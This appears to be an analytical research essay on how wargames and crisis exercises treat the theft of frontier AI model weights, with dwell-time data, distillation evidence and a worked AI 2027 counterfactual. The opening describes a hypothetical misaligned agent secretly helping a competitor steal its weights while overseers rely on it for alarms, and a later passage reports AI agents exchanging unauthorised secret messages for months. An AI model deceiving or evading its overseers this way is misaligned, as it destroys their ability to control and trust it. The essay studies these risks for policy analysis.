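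A reader of the *AI 2027* launch post suggested that Agent-4 could use its control of OpenBrain's network security to let a competitor steal its weights, in a way that was hard to detect and easy to deny. One of the scenario's authors replied that nothing like this had happened in their wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. Such a theft would be especially hard to notice because OpenBrain would be relying on Agent-4 to raise the alarm. Experienced players had not tried it, which is a reason not to treat the games as a full list of what could happen.

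One player's account of two variants of the exercise bears on whether having a model helps a country bring about a slowdown. In one, a US government that was unusually worried about AI proposed an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the worried and competent one, but it had far less leverage because the United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, and the AIs won. The player doesn't mention whether China had stolen the leading American model in that game. Each was a single game, and one of the exercise's organisers thought China could have pushed for a deal earlier and more aggressively. Still, the result fits the view that a government needs chips as well as weights to bargain from a strong position.

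### Other ways to decide a theft

*AGI development role playing game*, a variant of Intelligence Rising that a player posted online, adds a team for the AI alignment community and gives every team weaknesses that limit its actions. A designer could make poor security one of these weaknesses, so that teams with it would be less likely to notice a theft.

Contrary Research has a game, set in a world inspired by *AI 2027*, that uses no dice. Each round, five teams privately submit their decisions, and an AI game master processes them all at once and narrates the results. If one team tries to steal another's model, the game master has to judge from both teams' plans whether the theft succeeds and whether the victim notices. It also has to avoid revealing a secret theft when it narrates to everyone.

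## Crisis exercises for government officials

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants act as advisers to the US President during a crisis over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They all play the American side and learn of the crisis from a briefing, whereas Intelligence Rising has opposing teams. This makes the exercises a good source on what American officials would want to know about a rival's model and what they would do without that information.

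### How the format works

The format is older than the current interest in AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a "Day After" exercise about attacks on information systems and mentions earlier ones about the spread of nuclear weapons. The theft of model weights may not give an exercise as obvious a starting event as a nuclear test does, because the owner may not notice that a file has been copied.

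In the AGI version, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, which brings together the heads of the main departments, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on the crisis, using intelligence reports and public information. They ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action. In a second turn, the expert brings more news, usually bad, and the players repeat the process.

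The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and security weaknesses are much like today's unless the scenario changes them. Notetakers record which judgements the players' decisions depend on, what capabilities the players wish they had, and which plans they think should already exist. RAND chose this approach because it expects the government to deal with AGI mostly by reacting to crises, and thinks the government can at least prepare for them.

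RAND had run 52 of these exercises by October 2025, using nine scenarios, Girven reported in the newsletter of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. The exercises averaged about 13 players each and totalled more than 1,400 player hours. The centre has now run hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

### An attack by an unknown attacker

The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are reported around the world. The players learn only a week later in the story that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. By then, the agents are spreading through the world's networks and have begun to take over factories.

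RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had 11 analysts and one official. The exercise's findings about what officials wanted therefore largely reflect what analysts wanted.

All four groups argued about who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers ruled each other out. Players regarded an attack by China as an act of war, and wanted to act quickly to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China in an international coalition, and if it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever had attacked,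 such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might control.

The scenario involves no theft of weights, but one of the players' requests matters for stolen models. They wanted a quick way to identify the "origin or owner" of an AI agent, and a stolen model's origin and owner are different. Suppose China attacked the United States with a stolen copy of an American model. Investigators who recognised the model would trace it to an American company. They might then conclude that the company had lost control of it, in which case, by the players' reasoning, they should ask China, the attacker, for help.

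The company could check whether the attack had come from its own servers. If it hadn't, somebody else probably had a copy of the model, and the company would have learned of the theft only when the model was used. This would not prove theft, however, because a model that had copied itself to outside computers would leave much the same evidence.

Players also said they would act more aggressively if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. A government that didn't know whether a rival had its best model would face the same kind of uncertainty, although the players might well have reacted differently to a silent theft than to 26 deaths.

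An exercise run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, dealt with uncertainty about the intentions of a known opponent. On 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the House of Representatives defended American transport networks during a simulated crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 recorded Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, leaders would have to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking.

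The attackers in that exercise stole credentials, the passwords and keys that let someone into a system, not model weights. Defense One (2026) reported that some of the attacks seemed intended to keep access for later use. An intruder with that kind of access could later sabotage the network or copy something from it. Security staff at an AI company who found such an intruder would not know whether a theft had happened yet.

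### Rivals with unexplained abilities

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), covers six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI, which would have involved 60 to 96 participants at the usual group size. The scenario opens with American intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

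The players had to judge whether either claim was believable. Many recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. The players disagreed about China. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold back Chinese work, while those more worried about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

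By the second turn, the American company is an attractive target for theft, and China has a deadline that theft would help it meet. Yet RAND's key takeaways from the six runs cover verifying claims, speeding up progress and the value of being first, but not protecting the company's model. Whether China can reach AGI in 12 months depends partly on what it has already stolen, so a player who found the deadline absurd might have changed their mind after learning of a theft. The proposal to share classified data would also make a later break-in more damaging, because a thief might recover some of that data from a model trained on it.

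*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about the spread of a dangerous capability to many actors. The 119 participants included senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them. They asked for more intelligence and counterintelligence work and for monitoring of how the capability spreads, but gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

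That debate depends on how the other groups are getting their models. An American company can cut off its paying customers, but not a group that has the weights and runs them on its own computers, so a government has to deal with that group directly. The players' top priority makes sense in either case, since a new virus is dangerous even if no one knows which model helped design it.

RAND has also used this format in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 participants playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, an invented model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor appears with equal abilities, few safeguards and weights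 that anyone can download. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but this would give it no control over the new model.

A rival that suddenly equals a leading model might have stolen it, distilled it or caught up honestly. Which of these happened hardly matters for stopping the criminals, because nobody can recall weights that the public has already downloaded. It matters more for what officials do next, because if the competitor had copied FlowGPT, the government would need to secure FlowGPT's developer before it built a better model.

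The officials found that they depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them about its model. They wanted formal arrangements for sharing information, and thought public funding and government contracts could give them some leverage. After a theft, a government would depend on the developer in the same way, and a company worried about its contracts or share price might delay reporting it. The European exercises suggest that officials would have few other ways to find out.

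### The United States as the possible thief

China commits almost all the thefts in the written scenarios. In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, by contrast, China unexpectedly turns out to have a better AI for cyber operations than the United States does, and American officials have to decide how to respond. Officials facing such a surprise could try to acquire the Chinese system or disrupt it. Mitre (2025), in testimony titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, had urged the government to plan for a surprise in which China gets ahead. In October 2025, Girven listed Cyber Surprise among the scenarios that RAND had yet to report on.

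The United States would presumably have to steal the weights of DeepCent's model to acquire it, but it could make better use of them than China can make of stolen American weights in the scenarios. American companies have far more computing power than DeepCent, so they could run many copies of the stolen model and use them to help build the next one.

A theft, however, would leave China with the original, so the threat would remain. The United States would gain a similar weapon and a chance to learn which software flaws the Chinese system can find and to fix them first. Disruption might stop China from using the system for a while, but a model of a few terabytes is easy to back up, and the attack would probably reveal that the Americans had access to Chinese networks. A government that wanted to do both would have to copy the model before disrupting it, and China could use the model in the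 meantime.

The attempt would also be unusually difficult, because a country with the best AI for cyber operations can use it to guard its own networks. In *AI 2027* an AI monitor detects the theft of Agent-2, and here the United States would face a monitor better than anything it had. American officials would have the same reason as China's leaders in that story to expect only one chance. If China caught them, it might treat the theft as preparation for an attack.

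Officials would also have reason to ask whether the Chinese system might descend from a stolen American model, even if it outperforms every American model they know about. The thief could have taken a model that a company had not yet shown to the government. China could also have given a stolen model more training in hacking, or removed the safeguards that make the American version refuse to attack.

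If China's success comes as a surprise, that is some evidence of theft. Training a leading model from scratch takes many chips, a lot of electricity and months of work by a large staff, and intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing some of this. A country that has stolen a model needs much less. Suppose officials start with a 20% chance that any strong Chinese system is based on stolen weights, and that such a system would surprise them 60% of the time, compared with 20% for one China built itself. After being surprised, they should raise their estimate of the chance of theft to about 43%. These inputs are invented, but the estimate rises whenever a system based on stolen weights is more likely to surprise officials than one China built itself.

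Whether the system came from a theft would affect almost every option the officials have. If it was built from stolen American weights, the company that trained the original would already have a similar model. Its engineers could study how that model attacks and prepare defences without stealing anything from China, although further training might have changed the copy a good deal. The most urgent job would be to find out how the weights were stolen, because until then China might also steal any better model that the United States paid to develop. Players who assumed that China had built the system itself would have good reason to recommend speeding up American AI development, as many did in Two Moonshots.

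### What an opening briefing decides

Designers of these exercises decide in advance what the players know. In real life, signs of a theft would reach the government among thousands of false alarms and unrelated reports, and officials might overlook them. Someone would have to judge that they deserved a meeting of the Principals Committee. In the exercise, the committee is already meeting, so the players know that something serious has happened.

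Players can ask the expert questions, but this helps them only if the designers prepared an answer. If a player in Cyber Surprise asked whether the Chinese system behaved like a particular American model and the script didn't cover this, the expert could say that nobody knew or make something up, and the player would learn nothing either way. Similarly, if none of the prepared options involves checking American companies for a break-in, a group with two hours to settle a crisis may never think of it.

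The timing of new information is also fixed. In Robot Insurgency, the players learn who attacked after one week, however much effort they put into investigating. They wanted faster attribution, but the exercise can't show whether more investigation would have produced it.

A briefing that names the thief also makes many more responses possible. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) offers questions to guide government decisions about AI-enabled cyberattacks in seven areas: dealings with companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. Officials acting only on suspicion can ask companies to search their records, but they can hardly impose sanctions or retaliate. An exercise that opens with "China has stolen the model" skips the potentially long period when only the milder steps are available.

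The AI Futures Project's game opens roughly this way. To learn how much knowing about a theft matters, a designer would need a second version in which players hear only that China's models have improved sharply.

RAND is already considering something similar for Robot Insurgency. In future runs it may give some players the means to identify the attacker quickly, to see how much this helps. Such a comparison needs many groups, because players in the same room influence each other, so each group counts as one result. If five of six groups that knew of a theft recommended racing, and two of six groups that didn't know recommended it, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in four. With 30 groups in each version and the same proportions, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. An organisation that has run hundreds of these exercises could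 realistically run 60 more.

The two-turn format would also suit a test of whether officials would suspect a theft. The first briefing could describe a sudden Chinese advance and include a few weak clues, such as an unexplained transfer of data at an American company months earlier. Notetakers would record whether anyone connected the two. In the second turn, the expert would reveal the theft. The facilitator already asks players at the end to reassess their first decisions, and could also ask what they would have done differently. The exercise would show whether people in these jobs think to ask where a rival's model came from, but it would not give the odds of detection in real life, because the designers would choose how obvious to make the clues.

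## Whether detection is likely: expert polls and recorded intrusions

Dean expected the US government to learn of the theft in *AI 2027* within a month. That forecast started from small polls of attendees at AI security workshops. Records of real break-ins offer a check on it, although most come from other industries and involve much smaller files than a model's weights.

### The workshop polls

FAR.Labs, a workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, hosted both sessions. At the first, on 16 November 2024, the organisers asked the 30 participants whether they agreed that a state would "most likely" steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030. Of the 27 who answered, 21 agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed. The answers don't show how likely participants thought a theft was, since somebody who put the odds at 55% and somebody who put them at 99% would both have agreed.

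The same people doubted that security would improve quickly. Seventeen agreed that no company would reach SL5 without both government help and a law that required or strongly encouraged it. Fifteen disagreed that the government could bring a whole AI project to SL5 in under six months, even if it made this its top defence priority and spent more than $100 billion.

At the second session, held on Zoom on 23 January 2025, ten participants gave an average 46.9% chance that the US government would find out in under a month if a state stole frontier weights from the United States in 2027. They gave a 32.8% chance that the government would move urgently to bring security up to SL5 within six months if it learned that China had stolen a model with a perfect score on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions.

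Dean adjusted the first figure "up slightly", without stating a new number, and accepted the doubts behind the second, which is why reaching SL5 takes about a year in the forecast. Multiplying the two averages gives about a 15% chance that the government learns of a theft within a month and then moves that fast, though this estimate is rough because the second question was about China and a particular kind of model. *AI 2027* is more optimistic than the respondents about discovery and about as pessimistic about the response.

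Ten people is a very small sample, and it may have been nine, since the session record lists a response rate of 90%. The 46.9% is almost certainly a mean, because the median of ten whole-number answers would end in .0 or .5. A mean of 47 could come from ten people who all thought the odds were about even, or from five who were nearly sure the government would find out and five nearly sure it wouldn't. If the answers had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average view among all such people could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 66%.

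The respondents also chose to attend an event on AI security, so they probably know more than most people about how AI companies protect their models and probably worry more about theft. Dean describes them as security professionals, but it isn't clear whether any had worked in counterintelligence, which would be the most relevant experience for judging what the government would find out. Their answers are nearly two years old.

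### How little 46.9% settles

The question covered only the first month. In *AI 2027*, eight months pass between the theft and the committee's vote, so it matters a great deal whether the government later discovers the 53.1% of thefts it misses in the first month.

If the chance of discovery is the same each month, the share of thefts still undetected after six months is 0.531 to the sixth power, or about 2%. If the government discovers thefts either early or never, about half stay undetected. The result falls between these if half of all thefts are clumsy, with an 80% chance of discovery each month, and half are skilful, with a chance of about 14%. The average chance in the first month is still 46.9%, but about a fifth of thefts are undetected after six months, nearly all of them skilful.

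| Share of thefts still unknown after | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance every month | 53% | 15% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| Half clumsy, half skilful | 53% | 32% | 21% | 8% |
| Early or never | 53% | 53% | 53% | 53% |

All three rows are consistent with the poll. The first seems the least realistic, because the chance of discovery probably isn't constant over time. Security staff have the best chance of noticing the theft while the thief is transferring the file out, which may take only hours. After that they depend on records of network traffic, which companies eventually delete. The government might later learn of the theft from an informant, or from somebody who recognises the stolen model. The chance of discovery could rise again once the thief starts using the model, since more people would then know about it. The organisers could have settled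 much of this by also asking for the chance of discovery within a year.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Security firms measure "dwell time", the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins that Google's security consultants investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, but in espionage cases it was 122 days. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives them lasting access, stayed for 393 days on average.

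The workshop participants expected faster discovery than these figures suggest. If the chance of discovery were the same every month, their 46.9% would imply a median time to discovery of about 33 days, while a median of 122 days would imply only about a 16% chance of discovery in the first month.

However, dwell time is counted from when an intruder gets in, while the workshop question concerns the time after the weights are stolen, so dwell times tend to overstate how long a theft stays secret. If a spy spent a year inside a developer's network and then set off an alarm while copying the weights, the dwell time would be a year, but the victim would learn of the theft the same day.

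Scenarios and wargames don't always exaggerate by much how well thefts are detected. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a report by the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency CISA, the NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes one organisation that Chinese state hackers had entered by 11 April 2024. That day the hackers copied a database of account credentials from one server, and the next day they copied another from deeper inside the network. They still had access on 3 September 2025, almost 17 months later. Investigators could date both thefts to the day, but they couldn't establish how the hackers had first got in.

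A frontier model's weights are far larger than a credentials database, which is the best reason to expect that a victim would notice their theft sooner. But a thief with months to spare can copy them slowly. Copying a three-terabyte file over 122 days takes about 25 gigabytes a day, roughly the traffic of one continuous video stream, whereas the attackers in *AI 2027* move about 400 megabytes a second. The slow copy would be four months out of date when finished, but a rival six months behind would still want it.

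Volt Typhoon, another group of Chinese state hackers, has gone unnoticed for much longer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a joint advisory from February 2024, reports that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The group used valid accounts and mostly studied the networks and maintained its access. An intruder who does so little is hard to spot, so this case is better evidence about how long spies can stay inside a network than about what they can take from it without being detected.

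### What a late discovery reveals

A victim that finds an intruder may never learn what the intruder took. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), companies that keep network records for the standard 90 days can't see how a much longer break-in began or how far it went. After 393 days, those records cover less than a quarter of the intruder's stay. Some intruders also erase records. Mandiant recommends an alert that goes off whenever a system unexpectedly stops keeping them.

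Spies can exploit this practice. In late 2023, state hackers broke into F5, an American company whose products manage and protect network traffic for most of the largest US firms. Sources told Insurance Journal (2025) that the hackers then stayed almost inactive for more than a year, a common way to wait until a victim's old records are deleted. F5 discovered them on 9 August 2025. The hackers had downloaded some of the source code of its main product and information about flaws that it had not yet fixed. The sources blamed China, and a Chinese official called the accusation groundless.

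The F5 intrusion may be the closest parallel to a theft of weights, because the hackers took files central to a technology company's product. They stayed in F5's systems for more than a year and a half, even though the company sells security. But F5's account doesn't establish when they copied the files, so the delay between the theft and its discovery could be much shorter.

F5 waited until October to tell the public, at the request of the US Department of Justice, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025). The government thus knew of the break-in weeks before F5's customers and competitors did. After a theft of weights, a government might likewise ask the developer to keep quiet, and rival American developers would not know that China had caught up.

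An outsider, such as an intelligence agency, may also discover the theft before the victim does. According to Mandiant, victims in 2025 were the first to find evidence of a break-in 52% of the time, heard about it from outsiders 34% of the time, and heard from the attackers 14% of the time. Attackers usually announce themselves to demand a ransom, which a state that had stolen weights would have no reason to do. Excluding the cases where attackers told the victim, outsiders were first about 40% of the time.

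### Thefts and breaches at AI companies

The best documented case at an AI developer concerns algorithmic and engineering secrets. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

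Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* reported that Google became aware of Ding's activities only in late 2023, about a year and a half after the first uploads. A new set of uploads from China to a second personal account alerted the company. In December Ding signed a statement assuring Google's investigators that he had nothing confidential left, without mentioning the earlier transfers. Days later Google learned that Ding had spoken in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company.

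Google therefore knew that something was wrong before it knew how much Ding had taken. If Ding had stopped in April 2023, Google might have found out much later, or not at all, and a thief who wants a single file has less need to come back.

OpenAI noticed a break-in sooner but did not disclose it publicly. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) recounts that a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stole details of how it designed its technology, but did not reach the systems where it builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023, and also told the board, but decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. The press reported the breach in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff heard of it.

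| Case | What the intruder took | First known access or copying | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Over 2,000 pages of AI secrets | May 2022 | Late 2023 | March 2024 |
| OpenAI | Details of its AI designs | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 |
| F5 | Source code and details of unfixed flaws | Late 2023 | August 2025 | October 2025 |
| Unnamed BRICKSTORM victim | Account credentials and cryptographic keys | April 2024 | Not stated | December 2025 |

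Nobody in these cases had an AI agent like the one that raises the alarm in *AI 2027*. Such monitors might shorten the delays, but more recent evidence is mixed. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an attack by autonomous AI agents. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI was the one to reveal, days later, that the agents were its own. A state that had attacked Hugging Face would probably not have admitted it so quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that agents inside OpenAI had been exchanging unauthorised messages for months before the company noticed in early July.

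### Distillation, which leaves the weights in place

A developer that watches for a large file leaving its data centres won't detect distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that distillation gets around the defences American companies have invested heavily in to protect their weights.

Chinese rivals have distilled American models on a very large scale, according to a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They regard distillation as the core of the companies'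 strategy.

The advisory has at least one detail wrong. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until late September 2025. China rejects such accusations. When the White House made a similar one in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

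American developers noticed some of this activity. According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks in February 2026, and Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The reports came more than a year after the start date in the agencies' advisory. The developers may have known privately for much of that time, so the gap is an upper limit on how long they took to notice these campaigns.

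Distillation is hard to detect partly because no single company sees all of it. Chinese developers spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and switch to another route when somebody blocks one. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud sends the questions to Amazon, which promises not to share them with the model's developer. Each company may see only a modest amount of traffic that could belong to an ordinary business. The three agencies therefore want companies to share what they know with each other. They also suggest that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training.

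A developer that detects distillation may know who did it and how many questions they asked, but it has to guess how much the answers helped. CNAS explains that a proper test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American model's answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. A victim of weight theft, by contrast, knows what the thief's model can do if it knows which file the thief took.

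Few of the exercises include distillation. Anthropic's *2028* and one of ChinaTalk's three cases do, but *AI 2027* and CFG's "Arms race" depend on a stolen file, and Intelligence Rising treats theft as a single secret operation that succeeds or fails. In a game with distillation, the thief could choose how much to take each turn, the victim could limit the amount by turning away customers, and players would not need a single roll to decide whether the theft is discovered.

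A victim who misses the transfer of the weights is less likely to discover the theft later, because distillation can also explain a rival's sudden improvement. If a Chinese model began to reason and write like Claude, an investigator who accepted the distillation explanation that American agencies have now published might not look for a break-in.

### The intrusions that nobody found

All the recorded delays come from intrusions that somebody eventually discovered. Suppose 100 spies each break into a network. Defenders find 60 of the spies, half of them within 122 days, and never find the other 40. A security firm studying those 60 cases will report a median of 122 days, although defenders caught only 30 of the 100 spies in that time. The median could be the same if defenders had found all 100 spies or only ten, so it doesn't show how many intruders go undiscovered.

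The recent figures also leave out long stays that nobody has discovered yet. A break-in from 2025 that is found in 2028 can't appear in a report on investigations from 2025. Both problems make intruders seem easier to catch than they are. When the US government announced what it had found of Volt Typhoon, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, called it "likely the tip of the iceberg", VOA reported. The CNAS report similarly warns that public figures on distillation cover only the campaigns that companies both detected and disclosed.

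The record also has some bias in the other direction. A company that catches an intruder within an hour probably doesn't hire outside investigators, so the easiest cases may never reach Mandiant. Better searching can also make the record look worse. Once security agencies have published ways to recognise BRICKSTORM, more victims will find intruders who have been there for over a year, and each discovery raises the average. The rise in the median from 11 to 14 days doesn't necessarily mean that defenders got worse.

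The workshop participants faced the same problem. To estimate how often the government would miss a theft, they had to judge how many it had already missed, and nobody has a count of those. Some participants may have had useful private knowledge of individual cases, but only of cases that somebody had found. The record gives good reason to doubt that state espionage is typically discovered on the same morning, but it is not enough to determine whether the chance of discovery within a month is nearer 20% or 70%.

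Staged thefts would avoid the problem because the organisers know about every attempt. Mandiant advises companies to hire testers who imitate real attackers and to measure how long the security staff take to notice. An AI developer could have such testers try to copy a dummy file as large as its best model, without warning its security staff. If the staff noticed 14 of 20 successful copies within a month, the developer could estimate its chance of detecting a theft within that time at 70%, with a plausible range of about 46% to 88%. Hired testers are probably worse at hiding than a state's best hackers, so the developer should treat the estimate as an upper limit.

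## How the scenarios change if nobody notices the theft

*AI 2027* has no branch in which the theft of Agent-2 goes unnoticed. The hypothetical version below is based on the scenario's figures, but it is not a forecast by its authors, who might well disagree with it. In this version, the monitoring agent at OpenBrain misses the transfer in February 2027, or the attackers switch it off and nobody asks why. China then has Agent-2, and nobody in the United States knows.

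### From the theft to the committee's vote

If nobody notices the theft, the Americans act differently, but DeepCent's situation hardly changes at first. It still needs about a month to get Agent-2 running efficiently, and it still has about half of OpenBrain's computing power.

| Event in the original story | Original date | If nobody notices the theft |
|---|---|---|
| New security terms in OpenBrain's defence contract | Just before the theft | No change |
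| Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team | February | Later, probably by August |
| OpenBrain closes most of its outside connections | By May | Later, probably in August |
| The US attacks DeepCent's networks in retaliation | February | No retaliation, though covert sabotage continues |
| Both countries move forces around Taiwan | After the retaliation | Not in the spring |
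| OpenBrain's staff need security clearances | May | On time or a few months late |
| The government wiretaps OpenBrain's staff | August | No change |
| China steals weights | Once | Perhaps two or three times |

The government would have stepped in eventually. AI rises from fifth to second place on the administration's list of priorities after OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 and before China steals it. By August, the mood among the officials who know about the project is as grim as in the worst years of the Cold War, mainly because AI is doing most of the AI research. Even without a theft, the White House would have reason to take that month's security measures, such as the wiretaps.

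The delay still matters. If the year of government help that Dean expects OpenBrain to need starts in August instead of February, the company reaches security level 5 around mid-2028 rather than in December 2027. Superintelligence has arrived by mid-2028 in both endings of the original story.

The lack of retaliation matters less. Dean expects both countries to sabotage each other anyway, covertly at first, because a hidden bug can disrupt a project for weeks or months. Even if the Americans gave up sabotage, DeepCent's research progress multiplier in August would rise only from 10 to about 11. The main benefit of a spring without retaliation is a lower risk of a clash over Taiwan.

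The largest change is that China can steal again. Agent-3 is ready in March and takes up about ten terabytes. At the speed they copied Agent-2, the attackers could take it in under eight hours. When the theft is detected, the restrictions that follow stretch this to more than three months. China's leaders had expected OpenBrain to notice. When weeks pass and OpenBrain's network looks the same as before, they have to conclude that nobody noticed or that the Americans are hiding what they know.

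China might still hold back from stealing again, because if OpenBrain caught a second theft, its staff would search their old records and could find the first. If each of three thefts had a 70% chance of going unnoticed, independently of the others, all three would go unnoticed only 34% of the time. But a gap in the monitoring that hid one theft would probably hide another, so China's real odds are better than that.

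In the original story, the gap between the two projects grows from almost nothing in February to two months in August, or by about ten days a month. If China stole Agent-3 at the start of June and the gap then grew at the same rate, DeepCent would be about 1.3 months behind in October, when the committee votes on Agent-4. The committee wouldn't know about the theft and might have no recent intelligence, so it would probably still think DeepCent was six months behind.

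### A six-month lead that is really two months

Suppose the committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain stops improving its models for four months to work on safety. For simplicity, suppose also that the two projects normally advance at the same pace. OpenBrain believes it is six months ahead, so it expects to still lead by two months when the pause ends. If a hidden theft has cut its true lead to two months, it will instead be two months behind.

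DeepCent has fewer chips, however, so it probably advances more slowly. Let *r* be DeepCent's pace as a fraction of OpenBrain's normal pace, and measure the lead in months of OpenBrain's normal progress. Then:

- lead after the pause = lead before it − *r* × length of the pause;
- time needed to win back what the pause cost = *r* × length of the pause ÷ (1 − *r*).

The table applies this to a four-month pause. The slower paces come from AI 2027: 0.75 is the ratio of the two multipliers in February 2028 in the slowdown ending, 0.5 is how the scenario describes DeepCent's pace in August 2027, and 0.4 is the ratio of the multipliers that month.

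| DeepCent's pace | True lead afterwards (2 months before) | Believed lead afterwards (6 months before) | Months needed to win back the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 | Never |
| 0.75 | −1 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

If DeepCent moves at half of OpenBrain's pace, it catches up but does not overtake. Once OpenBrain resumes, it gains half a month of lead each month, so after four months it is two months ahead again. An undetected theft therefore need not ruin a slowdown if the thief has few enough chips.

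That result assumes no further theft. If China copied Agent-4 just before the pause, OpenBrain's true lead would start at zero. Four months later, OpenBrain would be two months behind, even if China worked at only half OpenBrain's normal pace. A safety pause can also set a developer back by more than the length of the pause, as it does when OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with the less capable Safer-1.

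OpenBrain would also underestimate DeepCent's speed. If DeepCent were six months behind, its multiplier in August would be about 3, against OpenBrain's 25, so it would progress at 0.12 times OpenBrain's pace. Believing this, OpenBrain would expect a four-month pause to shorten its lead by about half a month. With the stolen model, DeepCent's multiplier is 10, and the pause shortens the lead by 1.6 months.

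The hidden theft might even keep OpenBrain from getting the other American companies' chips, its best remedy. In the original slowdown ending, the President gives OpenBrain those chips in November because its lead is shrinking. Officials who believed the lead was still four or five months would have little reason to fight five large companies over them. OpenBrain would then have twice DeepCent's computing power instead of five times as much.

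In the original ending, China wants a mutual slowdown because it fears OpenBrain's new chips. If OpenBrain never received those chips, and DeepCent were level or ahead, China would have much less reason to ask for a deal. The Americans would have little reason to offer one, because they would think they were winning.

### A theft that did not happen

An unnoticed theft makes a developer's lead look larger than it is, so a slowdown is easier to choose but riskier to carry out. How much easier is uncertain, since the officials in the race ending find reasons to continue whatever the lead is. A developer can also underestimate its lead. Suppose OpenBrain finds traces of an intruder, can't tell what was taken, and assumes the worst, concluding that its lead is two months when it is really six. It keeps racing and rejects a four-month pause that would have left it at least two months ahead.

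These mistakes differ in how easily a developer can recover from them. A developer that pauses for too long may fall behind, but if it has more chips, it can catch up unless the rival does something irreversible first. A developer that races needlessly with a misaligned model may be unable to recover. In the slowdown ending, however, DeepCent's model is also misaligned, so falling behind it is dangerous too.

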